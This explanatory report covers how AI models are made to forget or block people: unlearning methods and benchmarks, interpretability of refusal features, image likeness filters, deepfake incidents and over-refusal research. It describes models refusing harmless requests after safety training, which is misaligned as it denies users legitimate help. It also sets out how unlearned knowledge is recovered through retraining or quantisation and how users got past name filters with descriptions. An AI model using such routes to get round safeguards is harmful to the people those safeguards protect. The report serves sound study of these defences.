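*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to names. The researchers broke the model's activations into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sport or a person. They then followed how these features strengthened or suppressed one another as the model produced a reply.

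In Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features appears to switch on by default whenever a user asks a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens it. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

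The researchers tested this account by altering the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty but aren't a clear refusal. Strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be very strong to have interesting effects, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

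If the account is roughly right, a developer could make a model decline questions about someone by disrupting its recognition of the name, while leaving every fact about the person in the weights. Removing only the facts could be worse, because a model that still recognised the name might invent some. Haiku recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy well enough to weaken its "can't answer" features, then credited him with a famous paper he didn't write. The same could happen with Brian Hood, whose original complaint was about invented claims.

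### What each method optimises

Ordinary training makes the right answers more likely by minimising the *loss*,

*L*(*S*) = the average of −log *P*(*a* | *q*) over the examples in *S*

where *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*. For unlearning, developers usually divide the examples into a forget set *F*, about the person, and a retain set *R*, which stands in for everything the model should keep.

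*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training on the forget set by maximising the loss, *L*(*F*). The loss has no upper limit, so training can continue until the model writes gibberish. A common precaution is to minimise −*L*(*F*) + *L*(*R*) instead, which penalises the model for getting worse on the retain set.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is a gentler version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give its objective in a form equivalent to minimising

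(2/*β*) · the average of log(1 + *r*^*β*)

where *r* is the probability that the model now gives to a forbidden text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and *β* controls how far the model may drift. As *r* approaches zero, the expression levels off and the training stops pushing so hard.

Developers can also train the model to decline. Maini and colleagues minimise *L*(*R*) + *L*(*F*′), where *F*′ is the forget set with its answers replaced by about a hundred variations of "I do not know the answer". *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In some unlearning experiments, the preferred reply is a made-up description of the person.

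Other methods edit the model's internal representations. In *representation engineering*, researchers prompt the model to respond as an expert on the person and as a novice, then compare the activations. Without changing the weights, they use the difference to steer the model towards ignorance while it writes, much as others steer it along the refusal direction. A method called RMU changes the weights by training the model so that text from the forget set produces activations pointing in a random direction, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same activations as before.

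### Forgetting 200 famous people

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built a test around 200 celebrities, chosen by Wikipedia page views. They assumed that a company can't find every document about a celebrity, so they gave each unlearning method only a name and a short description. The model itself then wrote the text for the forget set.

GPT-4 drafted the test questions, and the researchers kept those that Llama 3 8B could answer before unlearning. The set has 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions of nine types. Some put a command before the question or an agreeable phrase after it, and others use role-play, multiple choice, synonyms, background hints, a worked example or another language. The ninth type reverses the question so that the answer is the person's name. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*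 (2026) reprints an example in which a user calls *The Green Mile* deeply moving and asks who wrote the novel it is based on.

Another 11,379 questions test whether the model has kept related knowledge. After forgetting Stephen King, it should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

| Method | Blanks | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related knowledge |
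|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| Representation engineering | 29.8 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO with invented facts | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| Training to say "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |

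*Results for Llama 3 8B from Jin and colleagues, averaged over 100 people forgotten one at a time. Scores show how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, so a good method has low scores in the first three columns and a high one in the last.*

Training the model to say "I do not know" cut its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell only to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions but could still complete a sentence from the person's Wikipedia page. Gradient ascent did the least damage to related knowledge, but the model still scored 46.7 on the adversarial questions.

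Every method lowered the model's scores on questions about related people and works, by between 12 and 48 points. DPO did broader damage, cutting the model's score on a general trivia test from 53.5 to 25.8, probably because the training had rewarded the model for making things up. If so, DPO would be a poor remedy for someone who had complained about false claims.

Jin and colleagues also tried making a model forget several people at once. With gradient ascent, the model began to collapse at 30 people, while DPO and NPO couldn't remove the targets without damaging what it was meant to keep. Training the model to say "I do not know" was more stable. A company that honoured requests from public figures could easily have 30 people to remove.

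*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports a later test on the same benchmark, in which *ROME*, *MEMIT* and *AlphaEdit*, methods for editing single facts inside a model, lowered a Llama 3.2 model's recall only from 39.7 to between 37 and 39. Gradient ascent lowered it to 1.6 but ruined the model's fluency, raising its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13 to 976. These methods changed only three layers, so they might do better if they could change more.

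### Invented authors, where the right answer is known

Nobody can compare a model that has unlearned Stephen King with an otherwise identical one trained without any text about him. To make that kind of comparison possible, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They compared these with models trained only on the authors to be kept.

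They measured what a model still knew with a *truth ratio*,

*R* = average *P*(wrong answer) / *P*(correct answer, reworded)

with each probability adjusted for length. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. A statistical test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the model that never saw the authors. A *p*-value below 0.05 means that the two are easy to tell apart, so the unlearning has failed.

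None of the four methods tested reached the 0.05 threshold when there were two authors to forget, even after ten passes through the data. Some methods reached it when there were more authors, but they left the models useless. When asked about one author's plans, a Llama 2 model replied with a sentence that ended in "running running running".

The damage was greatest to knowledge closely related to the target. In one run, the model lost much of what it knew about the other invented authors and less about real authors, while its general knowledge hardly changed. A famous person is closely connected to far more people and topics than an invented one, so removing a celebrity may damage more of what the model knows.

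Newer methods do much better on these authors. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting the targets and answering other questions well, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. But a high score here may not carry over to real people. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoids tests that first add the knowledge to a model, because these can make unlearning look more durable than it is.

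### Getting the knowledge back

If a model has really lost a fact, training it on text without that fact shouldn't restore it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested this on models that had unlearned some of the invented authors or the Harry Potter books. They retrained one model on Harry Potter excerpts, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model had previously answered a question about Hermione with "Emily", but after retraining it gave her full name. Similarly, training on text about one of an invented author's books brought back the title of another book by that author.

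These attacks recovered the missing name or title more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it this way, and so can customers of a fine-tuning service.

Further training can also reverse the forgetting by accident. *BLUR* (2025) retrained models that had unlearned celebrities on text about films and other celebrities, on facts about car brands, and on meaningless filler text. All three reversed some of the forgetting, and closely related text generally reversed the most. A business that fine-tuned such a model to sell cars could bring back part of a celebrity's biography.

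A routine way of shrinking models can also restore knowledge. *Quantisation* rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ, so that the model takes up less memory:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ)

If the rounding step Δ is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested methods designed to protect those abilities on news articles and Harry Potter books. The models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight. Rounding to 8 bits, which uses smaller steps, made little difference.

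The effect was weaker on the celebrities in Jin's benchmark. After 4-bit rounding, the score on direct questions rose from 27.6 to 49.3 for gradient ascent but only from 36.1 to 42.7 for NPO. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), neither 4-bit rounding nor jailbreaks brought back what the model Yi-6B had unlearned, though retraining raised its score from 0 to 78.2, almost the original 78.9. Zhang and colleagues' explanation allows for this, since larger changes to the weights would survive rounding. They recommend making larger changes to selected parts of the model, but admit that the results depend heavily on the settings.

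### Telling the model to forget

A written instruction telling the model to act as if it had forgotten the person got the best scores on Jin's direct and adversarial questions. The instruction doesn't remove any information from the model, and it works only if the model follows instructions well. It was much less effective on Phi-3, a smaller model.

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, argue that researchers should compare unlearning with simple instructions and filters. GPT-4, given a short instruction to ignore Harry Potter, showed less familiarity with the books than a Llama 2 model trained to forget them. GPT-4 is a much stronger model, so the comparison isn't fair. On Llama 2 itself, the instruction halved the familiarity score but cut accuracy on a common-sense test from 58% to 19%.

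Instructions had no effect on the invented authors, but a filter that searched for names blocked 92% to 100% of answers about the authors to be forgotten and none of the correct answers about the others. Invented authors are an easy case because their names are distinctive and GPT-4 had put each author's full name in the questions. A filter for "Petra Vale" would also have to handle text about florists and ancient cities that share all or part of that name.

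Thaker and colleagues see little practical difference between hiding knowledge and removing it, assuming that users ask honest questions and can't access the weights. If a company had already published the original weights, unlearning would come too late. Their argument is weaker when customers can fine-tune the model, or when a regulator objects to the company holding the data at all. A filter also has to keep a record of what it hides.

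### Do the newest methods change this?

Sondej and colleagues make the strongest recent claim, an explanation of why retraining works so well. Text about a forbidden subject shares broad patterns with ordinary text. Most unlearning methods mainly disrupt these shared patterns, which damages the model's other abilities, and an attacker can then repair the patterns by retraining the model.

The researchers measured this overlap in a model that had unlearned biosecurity material. Retraining made 34% of its measured changes in the 50 strongest patterns in the forbidden text, and existing unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of theirs there. RepSelect weakens the strongest patterns in each update before applying it, which cut the share to about 6%. For a novelist, this might mean changing what connects that person to particular books while preserving what the model knows about novelists in general.

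The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five sets of material, including facts about real people from Jin's benchmark. After retraining, the probability of the forbidden answers remained below its original level, and the drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best rival method. A ratio like this can be large simply because the rival's drop was close to zero, and it doesn't show how much knowledge remained. The researchers also used general Wikipedia text to limit damage to the models' other knowledge, but that text may not reveal whether a model has forgotten a celebrity's colleagues.

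Other new methods also resist retraining better than the old ones. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model that had unlearned biosecurity facts with NPO got 74% of the test questions wrong. After retraining on 60 examples, it got 37% wrong, compared with 64% for a version with added protection. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports smaller recoveries of unlearned knowledge. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) held up better on the invented authors than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as training the model again without those authors. Even *BLADE*, which had a near-perfect score, scored lower after one round of retraining.

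Unlearning sometimes appears to work only because it has damaged the model's general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained models that had unlearned dangerous biology and hacking material. Models treated with the RMU method regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained very little, because the unlearning had also badly damaged their general abilities.

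These results make durable unlearning look more achievable than it did in 2024, particularly for a narrow body of technical knowledge. But most of the results don't concern people, and the largest model in the RepSelect tests had under 16 billion parameters. There is still little evidence that anyone could remove a leading chatbot's knowledge of a celebrity without damaging what it knows about the celebrity's friends, films and rivals.

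### What a web search puts back

Even perfect unlearning changes only the model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web can still repeat facts its model has unlearned, for example by finding a biography of Stephen King and summarising it. Unlearning would protect the witness in Osterby only if the chatbot couldn't find a page that names her.

A company would therefore need to control the search as well. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and adapts the invented authors to study it. It aims to make a search system withhold documents on one topic, such as an author's family, while still finding other documents about that author.

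Such a system may still let through a page that names the person. The model then has to decline even though it has just read the name, as in the safeguard OpenAI agreed to test for public figures' children.

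## Do name blocks work better in image and video generators?

Blocking a name works about as badly in an image generator as in a chatbot, because a user can describe a famous person without naming them. But the generator can also check the finished picture, which catches many images that a prompt check misses.

The harm in a picture usually comes from the likeness. A fake photograph of Petra Vale, the invented mayor of Osterby, taking a bribe can mislead voters even if nobody typed her name to make it. The company has more time to catch a fake picture than it has with text, because an image generator can hold the picture back until a classifier has examined all of it, while chatbots usually stream text as they write it. A likeness is also harder to disguise than a name, which can be written in a cipher for the reader to decode. A fake photo has to look like the mayor to fool anyone, so a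 classifier has a fair chance of recognising her.

### Checking the prompt, the upload and the finished picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes checks at each stage of image generation. A language model first reads the request and can refuse it. A second model, which can interpret text and images, then checks the prompt together with any uploaded photos, because a harmless photo and a harmless instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit. It also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

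A name filter on the prompt has the same trouble with spelling variants and shared names as it does in a chatbot, and it misses descriptions such as "the mayor of Osterby". Google lists "Celebrity" among the filter categories for its image generators, with one code for a blocked prompt and another for a blocked picture. The category covers photorealistic images of celebrities, but Google doesn't explain how the filter recognises one. A developer called mkcoder, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, reported getting the blocked-prompt code after asking for a close-up of "John Smith" with short brown hair and a sharp suit. A reply on Google's forum suggested removing the name, in case the model had associated it with a known person. A name that common is bound to belong to somebody famous, but this is a single report and nobody confirmed the cause.

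The prompt may contain no clue at all when the user uploads a photo and asks the system to put "this woman" in a prison cell. One way to find out who she is would be a face matcher, a model that turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists. The system compares the uploaded face, *u*, with each reference face, *v*, and blocks the picture if

(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|) > *t*

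The left side reaches 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The company chooses the threshold *t*, and a lower threshold catches more blurred or sideways photos of the mayor, but also more photos of other women who resemble her. The matcher also needs a reference photo of everyone it protects, so it can't protect a mayor whose photo nobody has added.

A longer list protects more people but produces more false positives. If an unrelated face has a probability *f* of wrongly matching any one entry, its chance of matching at least one of *N* entries is

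1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

assuming that the errors are independent. With *f* at 1 in 100,000 and 5,000 people on the list, about 5% of harmless faces would match someone.

Even a simpler judgement about a face can go wrong fairly often. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures into realistic adults, realistic children and everything else. Across almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Since the company didn't allow edits to realistic photos of children at launch, some young-looking adults probably couldn't edit photos of themselves.

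The check on the finished picture doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares it with the prompt check, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds, not just of real people. An automatic grader marked 685 of the 3,112 resulting pictures as breaking the rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of those and the image check caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 pictures. If the checks' mistakes were unrelated, only about 20 pictures would have got past both, so the checks seem to share some weaknesses.

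The two checks did less well on a version of the model that reasons before it draws, together catching 87.5% of the forbidden pictures. That version also produced fewer of them, at 6.7% of its pictures compared with 22% for the other version.

In OpenAI's later test of Images 2.5, 1.64% of the prompts in one category led to a forbidden picture that the checks would have let through. The category includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, but also religious satire and jailbreak attempts, so the figure isn't an error rate for likenesses alone. OpenAI wrote the prompts and graded the results in both tests.

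### What got through in practice

Most of the best-known failures came from systems whose providers already had some rule against what users were making.

| System | Rule or setting at the time | What got through | What the provider changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer, January 2024 | Terms banned sexual content | Sexual images of Taylor Swift | Filtered prompts more strictly |
| Midjourney, early 2024 | Rules against misleading images | Fake photos of Joe Biden and Donald Trump | Blocked images of both men |
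| Sora 2, living people, autumn 2025 | People had to opt in | Bryan Cranston's face and voice | Strengthened its safeguards |
| Sora 2, dead public figures, autumn 2025 | Allowed | Disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | Blocked King, and let other estates ask |
| Grok, January 2026 | Image editing open to free users | Sexualised edits of real women and children | Charged for access, then blocked such edits |

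The images of Swift spread on X in late January 2024. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, Microsoft's free image tool. Designer ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI later wrote that it had used safeguards with its DALL·E models meant to prevent any image of a public figure, so either Designer lacked them or its users got around them.

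Microsoft responded by strengthening its text filtering of prompts, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), citing 404 Media. That may have stopped the requests people were making that week, but users could still look for descriptions the new filter didn't cover. X's response was even cruder. It temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name, which would also have stopped fans looking for tour dates. Columbia Journalism Review reports that X restored the searches the following Monday.

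The popular image generator Midjourney tried blocking names before the 2024 US election. PetaPixel's *Midjourney ‘Close’ to Banning Trump, Biden Images for the Next Year* (2024) quotes Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, telling users that he made Trump pictures himself but that it was "probably better to just not" during the campaign. By 13 March, the block worked in tests by the Associated Press (O'Brien, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, 2024). But the technology site Engadget found that Midjourney still drew Trump from descriptions (Đuđić, *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president*).

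In February 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, tried election-related prompts on Midjourney, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio. It got past their safeguards 41% of the time, according to GZERO Media's *AI election safeguards aren’t great*. The center tested Midjourney again after the block on Biden and Trump. Midjourney produced misleading images in 40% of these tests, and in half of those about the two men it was supposed to block. One picture showed Biden being arrested.

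The February figure combines four tools, so comparing it with the later one doesn't show how much Midjourney's block helped. ChatGPT failed only 3.3% of the time in the later test, which shows that other safeguards could do much better. At that point OpenAI was still trying to prevent all images of public figures, while Midjourney was blocking two men but would draw almost anyone else.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found Grok, the chatbot built into X, had been producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. This failure in January 2026 had little to do with names, because users supplied the photos, and many of the people in them were private individuals whom no celebrity list would include. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. TechSpot found that this stopped only free users who made requests in public replies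 to Grok. Image editing still worked on X's desktop site and app, and Grok's separate app hadn't changed.

On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. According to DW, X also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Elon Musk invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested the block on edits wasn't working yet.

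The new rule was still a better design than a name block, because a system can apply it without knowing who is in the photo. The system has to recognise that the photo shows a real person and that the user wants to undress them, so the rule can protect private people as well as public figures.

### Opting out or giving consent

OpenAI loosened its image rules in March 2025. GPT-4o's image generator would draw adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and erotic or hateful images of anyone. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She didn't want OpenAI's staff to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so anyone the model could depict would decide for themselves whether to opt out.

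An opt-out protects only people who know about it and use it. Simon Willison wondered whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. A few weeks later, a University of Technology Sydney comment (UTS, 2025) noted that images of public figures were everywhere and that politicians had apparently either decided not to opt out or not heard of the option. OpenAI also has to recognise everyone who opts out, however a user describes them, so the list has the same weaknesses as any other blocklist.

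For photos that users upload, OpenAI's July 2025 guidance instead forbade editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI relied on users to follow this rule, since a photo doesn't record what its subject agreed to.

OpenAI's video app Sora 2, launched on 30 September 2025, was stricter about living people, whose faces and voices were supposed to appear only if they had opted in. Some early videos still included the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and he went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement on 20 October, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. A consent rule makes the company, rather than the actor, responsible for preventing unauthorised videos, but the company still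 has to recognise the actor to enforce it.

Sora in effect required consent from living people, but it allowed videos of dead public figures without asking anyone. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, Bernice King, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. OpenAI then blocked videos of him at his estate's request, according to Shibu's *OpenAI Is Prohibiting Sora Users From Generating Videos of Martin Luther King*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports the company's view that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that the figures' representatives can ask OpenAI to stop allowing it.

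Living people consented through a feature that OpenAI first called "cameo" and later "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how the feature let people add their own likeness and choose who could use it. They could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that included them, even other users' drafts. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who hadn't used the feature. When Sora began accepting photos of friends and family, OpenAI relied on the user's word that everyone pictured had agreed.

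### Satire, news and the person in the picture

The strongest reason to allow images of public figures without their consent is that a politician who could veto every picture could veto mockery. Cartoonists don't need a prime minister's permission. OpenAI cited satire, political speech, history and education among its reasons for dropping the old DALL·E block. Jang added that companies easily imagine the harm an image might do but rarely notice the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents. Name blocks also let a company choose who is safe from ridicule. In 2023, Midjourney banned prompts for images of China's president, Xi Jinping, so for a time its users could make fun of Biden but not of Xi.

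Jang's argument raises a problem for OpenAI's own opt-out, because the politicians who most dislike satire are the most likely to opt out. A consent rule would be worse for satire, since few politicians would agree in advance to be satirized.

The argument for consent is stronger when a picture is realistic. Such a picture can harm the person in it before they know it exists, as happened to Swift, and a later block doesn't remove the copies. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, the title of a University of Miami Law Review comment on Sora, describes this sequence fairly well. A realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs can also start as satire and become false news when somebody reposts it without the caption. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark in its images, which can help trace such a picture, but someone scrolling past won't see it.

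News organisations need fake photographs less than satirists do, because news readers expect a photo to show something that happened. An obvious caricature can illustrate a political story without misleading them. Blocking sexual images is even easier to justify, because neither satire nor news gives a good reason to make one of a real person without consent.

### The rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, mostly follow these distinctions. They ban non-consensual intimate content, impersonation, and using anyone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The likeness rule protects both private people and celebrities, and seems to allow a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photo. The policies don't mention the opt-out list, so a public figure can't tell from them whether it still exists. Sora's consent feature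 ended when OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026.

Google is more restrictive about realistic images of famous people. In documentation from November 2026, Google Cloud says the celebrity filter on its video generator, Veo, rejects requests for a photorealistic "prominent person". It also mentions an allowlist of approved customer projects. The filter doesn't protect people who aren't well known, so they have to rely on Google's broader bans on harassment and non-consensual intimate images.

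A filter can also block someone who has given permission. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer called Xerost said it had a signed licence from an artist and the artist's agency to make AI videos. A Google video model still rejected the artist's photo before generating anything. The developer asked how to prove that it had the rights, and a forum reply told it to contact a sales representative.

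## How many harmless requests does stricter blocking stop?

A strict filter can block hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one, even if it rarely makes a mistake, because so few people ask a chatbot for anything dangerous. The number depends on how strict the company makes the filter and how much it forbids. Anthropic has changed both several times since it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it has rarely published figures for both the harmless requests it blocks and the harmful ones it lets through at the same time.

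### Choosing a threshold

A safety classifier usually gives each request a score, and the system blocks any request that scores above a threshold. As with Google's filter settings, being stricter means fewer false negatives and more false positives. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. An invented classifier might give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
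|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 95 of 100 | 10,000 |
| Low | 99 of 100 | 50,000 |

At the low threshold, the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one stops four more harmful requests and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

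No choice of threshold improves both columns. To do that, the company needs a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If a new classifier still catches 99 harmful requests but wrongly flags only 0.05% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests instead of 50,000. Even then, 98% of its blocks are mistakes. To get that share down to half, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000. The same arithmetic applies to filters for common names.

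A company can still have good reason to accept so many mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the damage from answering a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, then blocking does less expected damage than answering when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Falling back to an older model lowers *B*, because the user still gets an answer. If it cuts *B* to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 1 in 100,000, which in the example is the chance that a random request is harmful. The company would then block every request that didn't look safer than average.

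The formula is only as accurate as its inputs. Nobody can measure *M* well for a disaster that hasn't happened, and *M* is smaller if the attacker could get the same help from another model. Users bear most of *B*, so a company may be tempted to underestimate it.

### How researchers count needless refusals

A model's own safety training can also cause *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers measure it by counting how many harmless requests a model refuses. Models rarely refuse ordinary questions, so researchers write test questions that sound harmful but aren't.

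XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts of this kind. A typical one asks how to "kill" a program on a computer. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because without them a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Developers can easily train on a few hundred handwritten prompts, and later researchers generated theirs automatically. OR-Bench, from 2025, has 80,000 prompts in ten categories, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark includes a smaller set that was still difficult for strong models at the time, and some toxic prompts to identify models that comply with everything.

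A company can't use a score on either test to estimate how many of its users will meet a needless refusal, because the prompts are deliberately awkward. A model that refuses a fifth of them might refuse one real request in a thousand. Researchers can also undercount refusals. Many search replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would have missed most of DeepSeek R1's evasive answers. If they test only the model, they also miss whatever the classifiers around it would have blocked.

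### Why safety training goes too far

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests paired with refusals. For example, a request might ask for help creating a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The model should refuse because of the fakery, but the example also pairs the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call such phrases *refusal triggers* and argue that they cause much of the over-refusal that follows safety training.

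Developers already try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers. The training minimises

*L* = *α* · *L*(refusing harmful requests) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(answering harmless requests)

where each *L* on the right is the model's loss on those examples. A value of *α* near 1 gives the refusals more weight, so the model resists jailbreaks better but declines more harmless requests.

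To isolate the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harm and keeping everything else. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. They then produced three rewordings of each, progressively further from the original. A request about stealing papers from a filing cabinet became one about opening the cabinet legally, and the loosest rewording was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

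They tested these on a version of Llama 3 with its refusals already removed. Before safety training, the model refused 4% of the triggers. After training with *α* at 0.2, it refused 71% of them and 45% of the loosest rewordings. Llama 2, which they trained with a different method, refused 67% of the triggers and 32% of the loosest rewordings. Both models refused harmless requests less often when the requests were less similar to the harmful training examples.

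Inside Llama 2, the harmless questions that the model refused also produced activations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered. That is only a correlation, but the proposed remedy tests the idea more directly. Xue and colleagues used the triggers themselves as the harmless training examples, each with a helpful answer. The model then sees nearly the same wording answered in one example and refused in another, and has to learn from the part that differs. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers:

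| Test on Llama 3 | Before safety training | With general examples | With trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths, refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries, refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts, refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful Sorry-Bench requests, answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The trigger examples worked far better than the general ones, particularly for maths and databases. But on this model, refusals were still above the level before safety training on every harmless test, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings them below it. The model also answered more harmful requests than it did with the general examples. When the researchers used looser rewordings as the harmless examples, Llama refused 55% to 60% of ordinary chat and answered only about 4% of harmful requests. So the threshold trade-off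 exists inside the model as well, though good examples make it less severe.

No company would release a chatbot that refused 96% of school maths problems, so commercial models refuse fewer harmless requests than these numbers imply. The explanation still suggests which harmless examples developers should collect. A few hundred harmless requests that resemble harmful ones teach a model much more about where to stop refusing than thousands of requests for recipes and poems.

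### Better filters, partial answers and verified users

Anthropic's main response is a better classifier. Anthropic writes a *constitution*, a set of rules that describe allowed and forbidden content, and uses a language model to turn the rules into training examples for what it calls *constitutional classifiers*. If the classifier blocks too much, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and retrain it without changing the chatbot's model.

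Anthropic's first published version of the filter, in early 2025, raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues' later version refused 0.05%. On 10 million requests, the first version would add about 38,000 refusals, and the later one would refuse 5,000. Both figures are Anthropic's own and come from filters for a fairly narrow set of weapons topics, so they are little evidence of how many requests a filter covering most of biology would refuse.

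OpenAI has put more effort into what the model writes. In *safe completion*, a training method that the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. During training, each reply earns roughly

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer scores close to zero however helpful it is, and a flat refusal scores poorly because it helps nobody. If someone asks the magicians' society's chatbot about the vanishing coin, it might explain how misdirection works in general without giving away the trick.

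Giving a partial answer suits questions that have both good and bad uses, because it doesn't require guessing who is asking. But the user may not notice the omission, and an attacker can combine partial answers from several chats. The effect on harmless requests is also harder to measure, since a reply that leaves out the one step a chemist needed doesn't count as a refusal. For example, GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks doesn't show how much honest security staff lose when Astra gives them partial answers.

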